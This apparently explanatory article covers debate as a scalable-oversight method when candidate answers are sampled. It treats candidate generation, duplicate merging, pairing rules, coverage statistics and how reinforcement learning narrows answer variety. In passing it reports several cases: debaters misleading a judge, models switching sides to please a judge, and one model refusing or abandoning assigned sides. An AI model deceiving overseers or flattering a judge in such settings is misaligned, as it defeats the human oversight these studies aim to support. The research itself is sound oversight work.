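# Debating among sampled candidate answers to open-ended questions

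## What is a debate among sampled candidate answers, and why would anyone need one?

In AI safety research, debate is a protocol in which two AI models argue before a judge, who decides which answer is right or whether one proposed answer is right. The judge is a human or a weaker model, and the debate is meant to help it reach sound verdicts on questions it could not settle alone. The best-known debate experiments used questions with two fixed answers. An open-ended question has no fixed answers to choose from, so a list of them has to be produced before the debate can begin. In the simplest case, a language model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in each attempt (researchers call this sampling), and the models then debate the resulting answers. This finite list of answers is called the candidate set. The candidate generator is whoever or whatever produces it, which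 can be an experimenter, a separate model, or the debaters.

### The oversight problem

Debate is a response to a problem with how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model toward outputs that score well. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by whether a person can demonstrate them or judge the result. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. A person can't demonstrate a robot's backflip, but can watch one and say whether it was any good. For other tasks, a person can do neither, because the answer is too hard to follow or has a flaw too subtle to notice.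 The search for training methods that still work on these tasks is called scalable oversight.

*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in 2019, gives the example of a client who hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist has an incentive to be lazy and wrong. A model with superhuman knowledge of physics that learns from the same layperson's ratings is in the same position. More recently, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) raised the problem for autonomous agents. An agent's task description is often high-level and somewhat open-ended, such as some data sources and a question to analyze, and even an expert would find the full output very hard to judge directly.

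### The protocol and its usual baseline

In the simplest form of the 2018 debate protocol, two agents see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's. The verdicts serve as the reward during training. After training, nobody needs to run the debate, because a user only wants the opening answer.

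Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an agent that opens with a falsehood loses to an opponent who finds the flaw, and honesty becomes the winning policy. They illustrate this with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a very strong player's move is good, but can ask another strong player for a countermove, ask for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score. The novice sees only one line of play out of a huge number of possible ones, but it is informative because strong players on both sides chose the moves.

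The argument also has a formal version, in which the judge is an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. By checking a single agent's answer directly, this judge can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. When it judges a debate with optimal play, it can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and also includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. Irving and colleagues called this only an analogy, and left it to experiments to determine whether the central claim holds for real models and human judges.

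Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judge still saw two possible answers and could question the consultant, but the consultant had to defend an answer picked at random, so about half the consultants argued for something false. They meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person relies on one expert who may be misleading them. It is a rather weak baseline, though. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, objected that a consultant is artificially handicapped when it must defend an answer it would not endorse. They preferred open consultancy, in which the model argues for an answer it generated itself.

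"Debate" also refers to a different family of methods, which try to improve an answer by having several models discuss the question in rounds and then take a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from debate before a judge, which aims to help a weaker overseer decide whom to believe.

### Two ready-made answers

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, using only those about science-fiction stories, which averaged about 27,700 characters. They kept the hard questions, which most annotators got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but all annotators got right with unlimited time. The debaters, most of them students from New York University's debate team, could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they chose to quote, which could total at most 250 characters per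 turn. Hiding the story created a gap between expert and overseer even though both were people of ordinary ability.

QuALITY offers four options per question, one of them correct. The experimenters kept two, the correct one and the wrong option that annotators had most often labelled the best distractor, and randomly assigned one to each debater. On every turn the judge stated a probability for each answer, such as 70% and 30%. The judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This rule rewards honest probabilities and discourages long debates. The two probabilities had to add up to one, so a judge could not record a belief that both answers were wrong, but had no reason to hold that belief because one answer was always correct.

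*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept this arrangement but used language models as debaters, which argued for a fixed three rounds before human or model judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended it to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Where a dataset had several options, the study kept the correct one and a random wrong one.

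Debate experiments were assigning the correct answer to one debater before QuALITY. The 2018 paper included a small test in which two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could see nothing else, and the experimenters chose in advance which program would be honest and name the true digit. In the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, one debater defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, used a partly open-ended format in which one model defended the official answer and its opponent invented an alternative. They chose not to make it fully open-ended because both debaters might then be wrong, which they worried would amplify the judge's biases.

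In each of these designs, someone who already knew the correct answer supplied it as one of the candidates. This makes sense for a study of judges, but it removes a source of error that matters outside the laboratory. Coverage is the share of questions for which the candidate set contains at least one correct answer. Selection accuracy is the share of covered questions on which the procedure chooses a correct candidate. With a ready-made pair, coverage is 100% and the judge's accuracy equals the selection accuracy. Without one, the share of all questions answered correctly is coverage multiplied by selection accuracy. For example, if 60% of candidate sets contain a correct answer and the procedure chooses correctly from 90% of those sets, it gets 54% of all questions right.

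### What an open-ended question takes away

When a user asks a model to write a program, explain an odd measurement or plan a trip, the number of possible answers is practically unlimited, so no judge could compare them all. A set of *n* candidates contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the judge has to read a whole debate for each pair, so ten candidates require 45 debates and fifty require 1,225. The set therefore has to be small, which means it can miss every correct answer. People may not notice when this happens, because there is no answer key in real use.

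With sampled answers, the judge also can't reason by elimination, because refuting one candidate doesn't show whether its rival is correct. When exactly one of two answers is correct, a judge who finds a fatal flaw in one knows the other is right, and can therefore reach the right verdict while understanding only half of the debate.

The 2018 protocol had no list of answers either. Each agent named its own answer, and Irving and colleagues expected competition to push both toward the right one. Some recent experiments have gone back to generated answers. In 2026 Elasky and Nakasako had models write their own solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles, and allowed the judge to rule that both solutions were wrong. Arcadia Alignment ran a larger experiment, described in *debate with self play best of n optimization*, a research note on debate as a training method. For each question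 the group sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. This took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost roughly 500 dollars per question. A weaker model then scored the branches of the resulting tree. The group considered generated solutions closer than multiple choice to how people would use debate in practice. Both teams chose tasks with correct answers they could check, so they knew afterwards which solutions were right, although the judge did not.

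### The pipeline, with one question followed through it

A debate among sampled candidates has five steps, although a given system may skip some or run two of them together.

1. Generate: one or more models produce answers to the question.
2. Merge duplicates: answers that differ only in wording become one candidate.
3. Choose which candidates to debate, and give each one a foil, meaning the answer it has to compete against.
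4. Debate: the models argue before the judge.
5. Decide: a rule turns the judge's verdicts into a final answer, or into the finding that no candidate will do.

In one of the physics puzzles that Barnes and colleagues used, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in a glass of water. Once the ice has melted, is the water level lower, higher or unchanged? The question becomes open-ended if we remove the three options and ask what happens to the level and why. The level stays the same because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, the meltwater weighs as much as the ice did, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing.

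Suppose that a model answers ten times. Five answers are that the level falls, because the bubble escapes and no longer takes up room. Three are that it rises, because part of the ice stood above the surface. The remaining two are that it stays the same, in one case because the ice displaces its own weight and in the other because the meltwater exactly fills the hollow that the ice had made. Merging leaves three candidates, provided that whoever does the merging sees that the last two reasons amount to one. (An answer that the level stays the same because ice and water are equally dense would be harder to place. Its conclusion is right and its reason is false.)

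The judge has time for one debate, and the system pairs "falls" with "stays the same". The debater for "falls" points out that the bubble takes up space and that this space disappears when the ice melts. Its opponent replies that the bubble makes the cube bigger but not heavier, so the cube floats higher, and the volume under the surface depends only on weight. A judge without much physics can follow this exchange. The judge picks "stays the same", and the system returns it as the final answer.

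Two faults can spoil this result. One is a candidate set with no correct answer. If the system had sent forward the two most frequent answers, the judge would have heard "falls" against "rises". A debate like this, in which both answers are incorrect, is a both-wrong round. Each debater could have refuted the other with true statements, and a judge who had to pick a winner would have returned a false answer after hearing good arguments. In this example, the model did produce the correct answer, but the third step would have discarded it. On a harder question, the model might never produce it.

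The other fault is a candidate set shaped by a generator that is biased or has a stake in the outcome. A generator with a stake in "falls" could leave "stays the same" off the list, or keep it but pit "falls" against an absurd alternative, such as the water level doubling. The judge would then choose the generator's preferred answer, even though the debate was orderly. This can happen without bad intent. The model in the example answered "falls" in half of its samples, and a system that treats frequency as a sign of quality would carry that bias into the debate.

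## How is the candidate set built?

A correct answer can be lost at several points between a model's first attempt and the judge's verdict. A question that is easy to get wrong shows where this can happen: how many times in 24 hours do a clock's hour and minute hands form a right angle? The answer is 44, because the minute hand gains 22 full turns on the hour hand in that time and forms a right angle with it twice during each turn.

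Suppose a model answers the question ten times. Five samples give 48 (twice an hour), three give 24 (once an hour), one gives 44, and one gives 22, which would be right for twelve hours. Merging identical answers leaves four candidates with counts of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the correct answer, 44, has a count of 1.

### Generating the answers

When one model gives all the answers, a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a score for every possible token. The system divides each score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at temperature 2. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the top token, so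 ten samples are nearly identical. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training models to learn from conflicting solutions. Its tests used temperature 1 and discarded the least likely tokens, up to 10% of the total probability.

Temperature varies the wording and sometimes the line of reasoning, but every sample still comes from a model with the same knowledge and biases. Ten samples are like ten rolls of one loaded die, independent of each other but weighted towards the same face. If the model tends to count "twice an hour", more samples will mostly produce more answers of 48. A higher temperature makes rare answers like 44 more likely, but it also adds random errors.

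The problem gets worse when the answers influence one another, as when several copies of a model read each other's drafts. For this case, Liu and colleagues give the effective number of answers as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the actual number and *ρ* measures how strongly the answers are correlated. With *ρ* at 0.3, ten answers are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and fifty to only 3.2. The formula describes how reliable a majority vote is, and it assumes that the correct answer is the most likely one. In the clock example it isn't, so even fully independent samples would favor a wrong answer.

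Changing the prompt can produce answers that repeating the same prompt misses. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) uses a single prompt that asks a model for an answer with its reasoning, then for the case for a plausible alternative, then for its confidence in each. One call yields two candidates, and the second may be an answer the model would rarely have given without being asked for an alternative.

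Rewording a question can change a model's answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put 300 moral and opinion questions to four models, repeated them in paraphrase, and dropped every question on which any model changed its position, which left 145. Models may well be steadier on questions with a definite answer, but some of the counts in a candidate set probably reflect how the question was phrased.

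Different models should have different blind spots, although they are trained on much of the same text. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) isolates the effect of mixing models by comparing three copies of one model with models from different families under the same debate protocol. Its questions are matters of opinion with no single correct answer, so it can measure how much the models disagree but not whether the additional answers are good.

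A system can also ask one model for a list of distinct answers in a single reply. The model can see what it has already written, so it is less likely to repeat itself, and 44 might appear in a list of four even though it is rare among the samples. But such a list has no counts, so later steps can't use a rule based on frequency. A model asked for four answers will also usually give four, even if some of them aren't serious candidates.

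Most designs fix the candidate set before the debate starts, but candidates can also be revised during it. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), which covers turning verbal problem descriptions into optimization models, had two teams of agents each produce a solution. In one arrangement, a separate judge picked one of the two. In the other, the teams criticised each other's work and revised their own. When both solutions were wrong, the judge could only pick a wrong one, but teams that exchanged criticism could still improve theirs.

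### Merging duplicates

For numerical answers, a program extracts the final answer from each sample and groups exact matches. This is quick, but it treats 0.5, 1/2 and 50% as three different answers. Suppose two of the five samples for 48 say "twice an hour" and never give the total. The program now finds five candidates, with counts of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which leaves 48 tied with 24. If the system debates every pair, one round will set 48 against "twice an hour", and the debaters will have to invent a disagreement.

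False disagreement can also affect the final decision. *CortexDebate* (2025), a system whose models debate and then vote, counts a question as failed if all the final answers differ. If answers are matched too literally, a rule like this could fail a question on which the models agree but format their answers differently.

The opposite error, merging answers that differ, is worse for the correct answer. Suppose the only correct sample reads "22 in each half of the day", which makes 44. A program that looks for a number will extract 22 and group the sample with the wrong answer 22. The correct answer was sampled, but merging has removed it from the set, and nobody could tell from the merged list.

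Programs that look different can do the same thing, so it makes more sense to compare code by its behaviour, by running every program on the same inputs and grouping those that give the same outputs. Two programs can agree on every test and still differ on an untested input, so tests that cover too few inputs hide real disagreements. A broken test can also separate two correct programs.

Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, and ambiguous specifications in 208. After their repairs, the judge's measured accuracy rose by 20 to 25 percentage points, though they used the tests to score solutions, not to merge them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports similar trouble with machine-made correctness labels, and lists BigCodeBench among the datasets that the project abandoned because of poor answer quality.

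When answers are written in prose, a person or another model has to judge whether two of them mean the same thing, and the standard for this is hard to choose. If only the conclusions have to match, a sound explanation and a false one can be merged into a single candidate, and the debaters may then defend the false one. Requiring the reasons to match as well can turn one explanation into two competing candidates because it was worded differently.

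Some answers differ only because the question has two readings. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 mistakes that their strongest judge made on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit common falsehoods from models. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by choosing the reading that suited its answer. If the clock question had said "in a day", a debater could have defended 22 as the figure for twelve hours of daylight. Merging can't fix this because the two answers really are different, so somebody has to fix the question.

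### Choosing what to debate

Four candidates make six possible pairs, and a larger set soon has too many pairs to debate them all. The rule for choosing which pairs to debate determines whether the judge sees 44.

Debating only the two most frequent answers would save money, but here it guarantees a debate between two wrong answers (48 and 24), as it did with the melting ice. Liu and colleagues nevertheless found evidence for the rule when they compared it with drawing two samples at random. During training, each model read two of its own earlier solutions to a mathematics problem and then wrote a new answer, which a program checked. Afterwards, five copies of the model answered test problems, read one another's answers once, and voted. Averaged over four benchmarks, the largest model scored 61.6% after training on the most frequent pair and 60.0% after training on random pairs. The middle-sized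 model scored 57.7% and 55.6%, and the smallest scored 35.8% either way.

This is weaker support than it looks for using the rule with a judge. The training only used problems on which some samples were right and others wrong. More importantly, the model could read two wrong solutions and write a correct third one, whereas a judge has to choose from the pair. Debating the two most frequent answers is a reasonable bet when the most frequent answer is usually correct, but then the debate has fewer errors to correct.

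Random pairing gives the correct answer, 44, a slightly better chance of reaching the judge, and how much better depends on when the system merges duplicate answers. The ten raw samples make 45 pairs. The one sample that answers 44 is in 9 of them, so it has a 20% chance of reaching the judge. In 13 of the pairs, both samples give the same answer. If the system merges duplicates first and then draws two of the four candidates, 44's chance rises to 50%, because 48 and 24 are each counted only once.

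Another option is to pair the most frequent answer with the one that differs most from it. This avoids debates between near-duplicates, but the choice depends on how difference is measured. By numerical value, 22 is the furthest from 48 and 44 is the closest. But 44 might be the most different in its reasoning, since it is the only answer that comes from working out how fast one hand gains on the other. A correct answer may also differ from a popular mistake by only one step or one forgotten case, and choosing the most different answer will tend to miss it.

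Debating every pair guarantees that the correct answer, 44, is included. It appears in three of the six rounds, and if the judge decides all three correctly, it finishes with three wins, which no other answer can match. In the other three rounds both answers are wrong, but one of them still wins. If 48 beats both 24 and 22, a single mistaken verdict in the round between 48 and 44 puts 48 first.

The remaining option is to drop the pairs and have a critic challenge each answer separately, as in proposer-critic debate. This takes four rounds in the example, one of which is about 44. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, the judge read each critique of a solution and then gave a probability that the solution was right. The group scored each solution by how well it held up against its more damaging critiques, and favoured the solutions with the highest scores. This kind of system can work without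 merging, since a duplicate only means that the judge examines the same answer twice. However, the judge has to decide whether 44 is right without comparing it directly with 48.

| Rule | Rounds | Does 44 reach the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Two most frequent answers | 1 | No |
| Two raw samples at random | 1 | 20% chance |
| Two merged candidates at random | 1 | 50% chance |
| Most frequent against most different | 1 | Only if the measure of difference happens to pick it |
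| Every pair | 6 | Yes, in three rounds |
| Each answer alone against a critic | 4 | Yes, in one round |

Some systems first decide whether to hold a debate. Fan and colleagues trained a small classifier on 41 features of the model's answer and its argument for the alternative, such as hedging words and stated confidence. Their system holds a debate only if the classifier predicts that the first answer is wrong and that a debate could correct it. This cut token use by up to 92%. The system deliberately skips debate for confident mistakes as well as for correct answers, because Fan and colleagues consider coherent but flawed reasoning hard to correct through debate.

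### Assigning the sides

Once there is a pair of answers, each needs a debater. The experimenter can assign the sides, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), where the judge's instructions give two opposing statements and name the debater assigned to each. This guarantees that the debaters argue opposing sides, but it may also force a model to defend an answer it would never have given. How well it can do that depends partly on where the wrong answer came from.

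Kenton and colleagues had to produce wrong options for datasets that came without them. For GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 school-level word problems, they had a model write 32 short programs, ran them, and used the answer key to pick one with the right result and one with a wrong result. The candidates are therefore sampled and merged by behaviour, and the answer key guarantees that one of the two is correct. This method excludes any problem on which all 32 programs were right or all were wrong. For PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, they made the wrong option by swapping "is" and "is not" throughout the correct chain of reasoning.

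The wrong program came from a model's attempt at a correct answer, whereas hardly any solver would produce the negated chain. Yet the judge sometimes failed to recognize that the negated chain was false, too. Of the 12 failures on PrOntoQA that the study examined, 11 came from the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater had often pointed out the actual flaw.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes pilots at New York University that show what can go wrong when a model has to defend a falsehood written for the purpose. People who couldn't program had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. One output was correct, and GPT-4 had written the other to be plausible but wrong. The team assigned the sides, and each pilot had only ten debates and ten consultancies.

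In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo argued about fairly easy questions and defended the wrong outputs badly. For example, one function counted the sentences that began with "I", and its input was "Hello world". The consultant for the wrong answer, 1, resorted to talking about the function's "abstract" logic. In another round, a debater admitted that its answer was implausible. Judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and in all 10 consultancies.

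For the second pilot, the team switched to harder questions and to Claude 3 Opus. On easy questions, this model often refused to argue for the wrong answer or changed sides halfway. Harder questions reduced that problem, but debaters arguing for the correct answer made more mistakes. Judges were right in 8 debates and 9 consultancies. Oddly, they were more confident in the correct answer after hearing a consultant argue against it (87.5% on average) than after hearing one argue for it (about 66%).

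The postmortem doesn't treat this as evidence against debate, which seems fair, because if a lone consultant can't fool a layperson, the experiment hasn't created the problem that debate is meant to solve.

Some answers are also easier to defend than others, so when Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) compared debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they ran every debate twice, with the sides swapped. Their training reward was the judge's confidence, which required no answer key. But they had already used the key to choose the answers, pairing the correct one with the best distractor, as Michael and colleagues had done.

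Debaters can also choose their sides. In what Kenton and colleagues call open debate, one debater defends the answer the model prefers, and its opponent defends the other. The researchers reused existing debates and checked which debater's answer matched the one the model gave when it answered directly. On the text-only tasks with no hidden article, the preferred answer was correct 84% of the time.

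That is still a choice between two ready-made answers. Elasky and colleagues let the proposer write its own answer and the critic decide whether to agree, so neither has to argue for an answer it would reject. The clock example shows a possible problem with this. A critic built on the same model would probably also arrive at 48, and might then endorse 48 and attack 44.

Carro and colleagues tested how much a debater's belief in its side matters. They defined a model's belief as its most frequent answer over five attempts, so the model in the clock example believes the answer is 48. Four models debated the 145 remaining questions with a weaker model as judge, and all four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments that the same model made for each side, it rated the arguments for the side the model didn't believe as clearer and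 more relevant.

The study presents the advantage in persuasion as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But its questions have no correct answers, so it can't show that the advantage favours the truth. The advantage favours whatever the model already tends to say. This helps the correct answer when most samples are right, but in the clock example it would help 48, and 44 would get the weaker advocate.

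Letting debaters choose their side doesn't guarantee that they argue sincerely either. In the same study, the models picked a side after reading a description of a judge whose outlook clashed with their own belief. They often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, which they rarely did without the description. If two debaters expect the judge to lean towards 48, both may want to defend it, and the system will have to assign one of them the other side to have a debate.

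## How often does the candidate set contain a correct answer?

In the clock example, one of the ten samples gave the correct answer, 44, which was partly luck. If the model has a 10% chance of answering 44 on each attempt, another ten samples might not include it, and then the judge would not see it no matter how the answers were merged or paired.

### The formula for one question

Let *p* be the probability that a single sample is correct. If the *k* samples are independent, all of them are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

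When *p*, the chance that a single sample is correct, is 0.1, ten samples include a correct answer 65% of the time, and 29 samples include one 95% of the time. When *p* is 0.01, reaching 95% takes 299 samples.

Repeated samples from one model are independent, and *p* already reflects any bias they share. For example, a model that tends to answer 48 to the clock question has a low *p* for that question. The formula does not hold when copies of a model read each other's drafts or when one reply lists several answers.

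### Estimating coverage from samples

Nobody knows *p* in advance, so researchers estimate coverage from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, did this for Codex, a model that writes programs. Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* programs passes a problem's tests. Drawing *k* programs and checking whether any of them passes gives only a yes or a no for each problem, which makes the result noisy. They therefore drew a larger number of samples, *n*, counted the correct ones, *c*, and worked out what share of all possible sets of *k* samples would contain a correct one:

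pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The final figure is the average over all problems. The same calculation, with *n* = 10, *c* = 1 and *k* = 2, gave the 20% chance that 44 would reach the judge in a random pair of raw samples.

Estimating *p* as *c*/*n* and putting that into the first formula gives a result that is too low on average. For the clock question and *k* = 5, it gives 41%, whereas exactly half of the 252 possible sets of five contain the correct sample. This happens because coverage rises steeply when *p* is small and then flattens, so underestimating *p* lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

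On 164 hand-written programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. For one of the smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct, so variety helps and wrong programs don't lower the score. In a debate, however, each wrong candidate takes up rounds and gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

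### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose half the questions in a test have *p* = 0.4 and the other half have *p* = 0.01. Ten samples will cover 99.4% of the easy half and 9.6% of the hard half, or about 54.5% of the whole test. If we use the average *p* of 0.205 for every question, the formula predicts 90%. Even a hundred samples cover only 82% of the test, which is less than that prediction for ten.

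Success rates vary like this on real tests. Chen and colleagues show three problems that Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. Ten samples would almost always include a correct answer to the first problem, and would include one about 84% of the time for the second and 5% of the time for the third.

The spread is also a reason to mix models. For example, suppose model A has *p* = 0.1 on one question and 0.3 on another, and model B has the reverse. Ten samples from either model alone cover one question 65% of the time and the other 97%, an average of 81%. Five samples from each model cover each question 90% of the time. If one model is better on every question, though, replacing some of its samples with the other's lowers coverage.

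In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out how the spread in *p* across questions affects coverage as the number of samples grows. On a single question, each new sample multiplies the chance of a miss (no correct answer among the samples) by 1 − *p*, so that chance falls exponentially. Across a test, the average miss rate falls much more slowly, because the easy questions are soon covered and nearly all the remaining misses come from hard ones. For example, if *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average miss rate after *k* samples is 1/(*k* + 1), which is 9% after ten samples. If every question had *p* = 0.5, the miss rate after ten samples would be 0.1%.

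How quickly misses fall depends mostly on how many questions have a *p* close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of such questions behaves like *p* raised to the power *b* − 1, misses eventually fall in proportion to *k* raised to the power −*b*. (Strictly, this describes the negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the miss rate once coverage is high.) If *b* is 0.3, taking ten times as many samples only halves the misses. They checked the argument on 128 mathematics problems with Pythia, a family of small language models. Misses fell exponentially on each problem but as a power of *k* on average, and there were enough very hard problems to explain the difference.

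### What thousands of samples achieve

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. The models are now old, but few studies have drawn so many samples. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, covered 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. A Pythia model with only 160 million parameters rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Coverage often grew by a similar number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in samples, until it approached 100%.

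Extra samples don't always help. All eight Pythia models solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code. When *p* is zero or effectively zero, the only remedy is to use a different generator.

Coverage figures also depend on how experimenters check answers. In mathematics they usually compare only the final number, so a lucky guess counts as correct. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the right number on school-level problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. Among problems that the model rarely got right, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. Programming tests can also reject correct solutions. For 35 of 122 problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset presents as correct.

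### Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of answers?

Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train models for mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This raises *p* on many questions, but it may also make the samples so similar that rare correct answers disappear.

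*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, did add new solutions.

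One objection is that large samples reward guessing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and reports that training then helps at every number of samples. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand, on school-level problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Guessing can't explain much of the result on those problems, although on a harder competition the check covered only six problems per model. A guessed answer can still be useful in a debate, because the debater who defends it can look for a better argument.

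In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation compatible with both views. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same problems 20 times, with eight attempts per problem in each pass. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its average single-sample accuracy on two benchmarks barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They explain that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't raise coverage but still concentrates the samples on fewer solutions.

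This suggests training only on problems with no success in eight attempts. When Chen and colleagues did this, coverage on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Even ordinary training led the model to solve some problems it hadn't solved before, though it stopped solving a larger number of others. Chance could explain some of these gains and losses. If *p* is 0.002, a model fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time, so a problem can look unsolvable in one run and solvable in the next.

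Other papers give different causes for the narrowing or dispute how general it is. Nguyen (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, reports that learning to solve some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the narrowing to training on the model's own samples, and predicts that search or distillation will widen coverage because they bring in solutions from outside. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain with one sample brings a loss at larger *k*, but cites earlier work in which prolonged training kept the trained model ahead.

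Combining the trained model with the base model may keep most of the accuracy without giving up the variety. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes the next token from the trained model at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' most likely tokens differ, and samples from the base model everywhere else. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training and covered more problems with 256 samples than the trained model did. The same paper reports 3.2 distinct openings in 16 responses from the trained model and 15.6 from the base model, but responses with the same opening can still end in different answers.

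The trained model is probably the better generator for a debate among four or ten candidates, because base models overtake it only when more answers are sampled. The trained model's narrower range of answers matters more in a system that draws fifty or more answers before choosing which to debate.

### A current case: open problems in mathematics

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how low coverage can be on very hard questions. Its benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of 300 dollars and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

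Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, the model solved five of the 68 conjectures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that 56 of the 63 unsolved conjectures had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total.

The results for individual conjectures resemble the example of the two halves. GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, so *p* is probably high for both. It solved a third in two of four attempts, and two more in one of three attempts each. For most of the rest, *p* may be close to zero, but there were too few attempts to establish that. Even if *p* were 0.2, three attempts would all fail about half the time.

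Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the conjectures as solved by October 29, 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Low coverage therefore depends on the question, the generator and the budget together, and it can change within weeks. But we can't work out *p* from a list of published solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator" because nobody reports the failed attempts.

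The Lean requirement probably makes coverage look lower than it would be for proofs in ordinary prose. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, its argument took 18 pages, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. It was that long mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the argument relied on. A candidate set of prose proofs might contain a correct one that the model could not have turned into Lean within the budget, but the judge would have to find it without using Lean to check the proofs.

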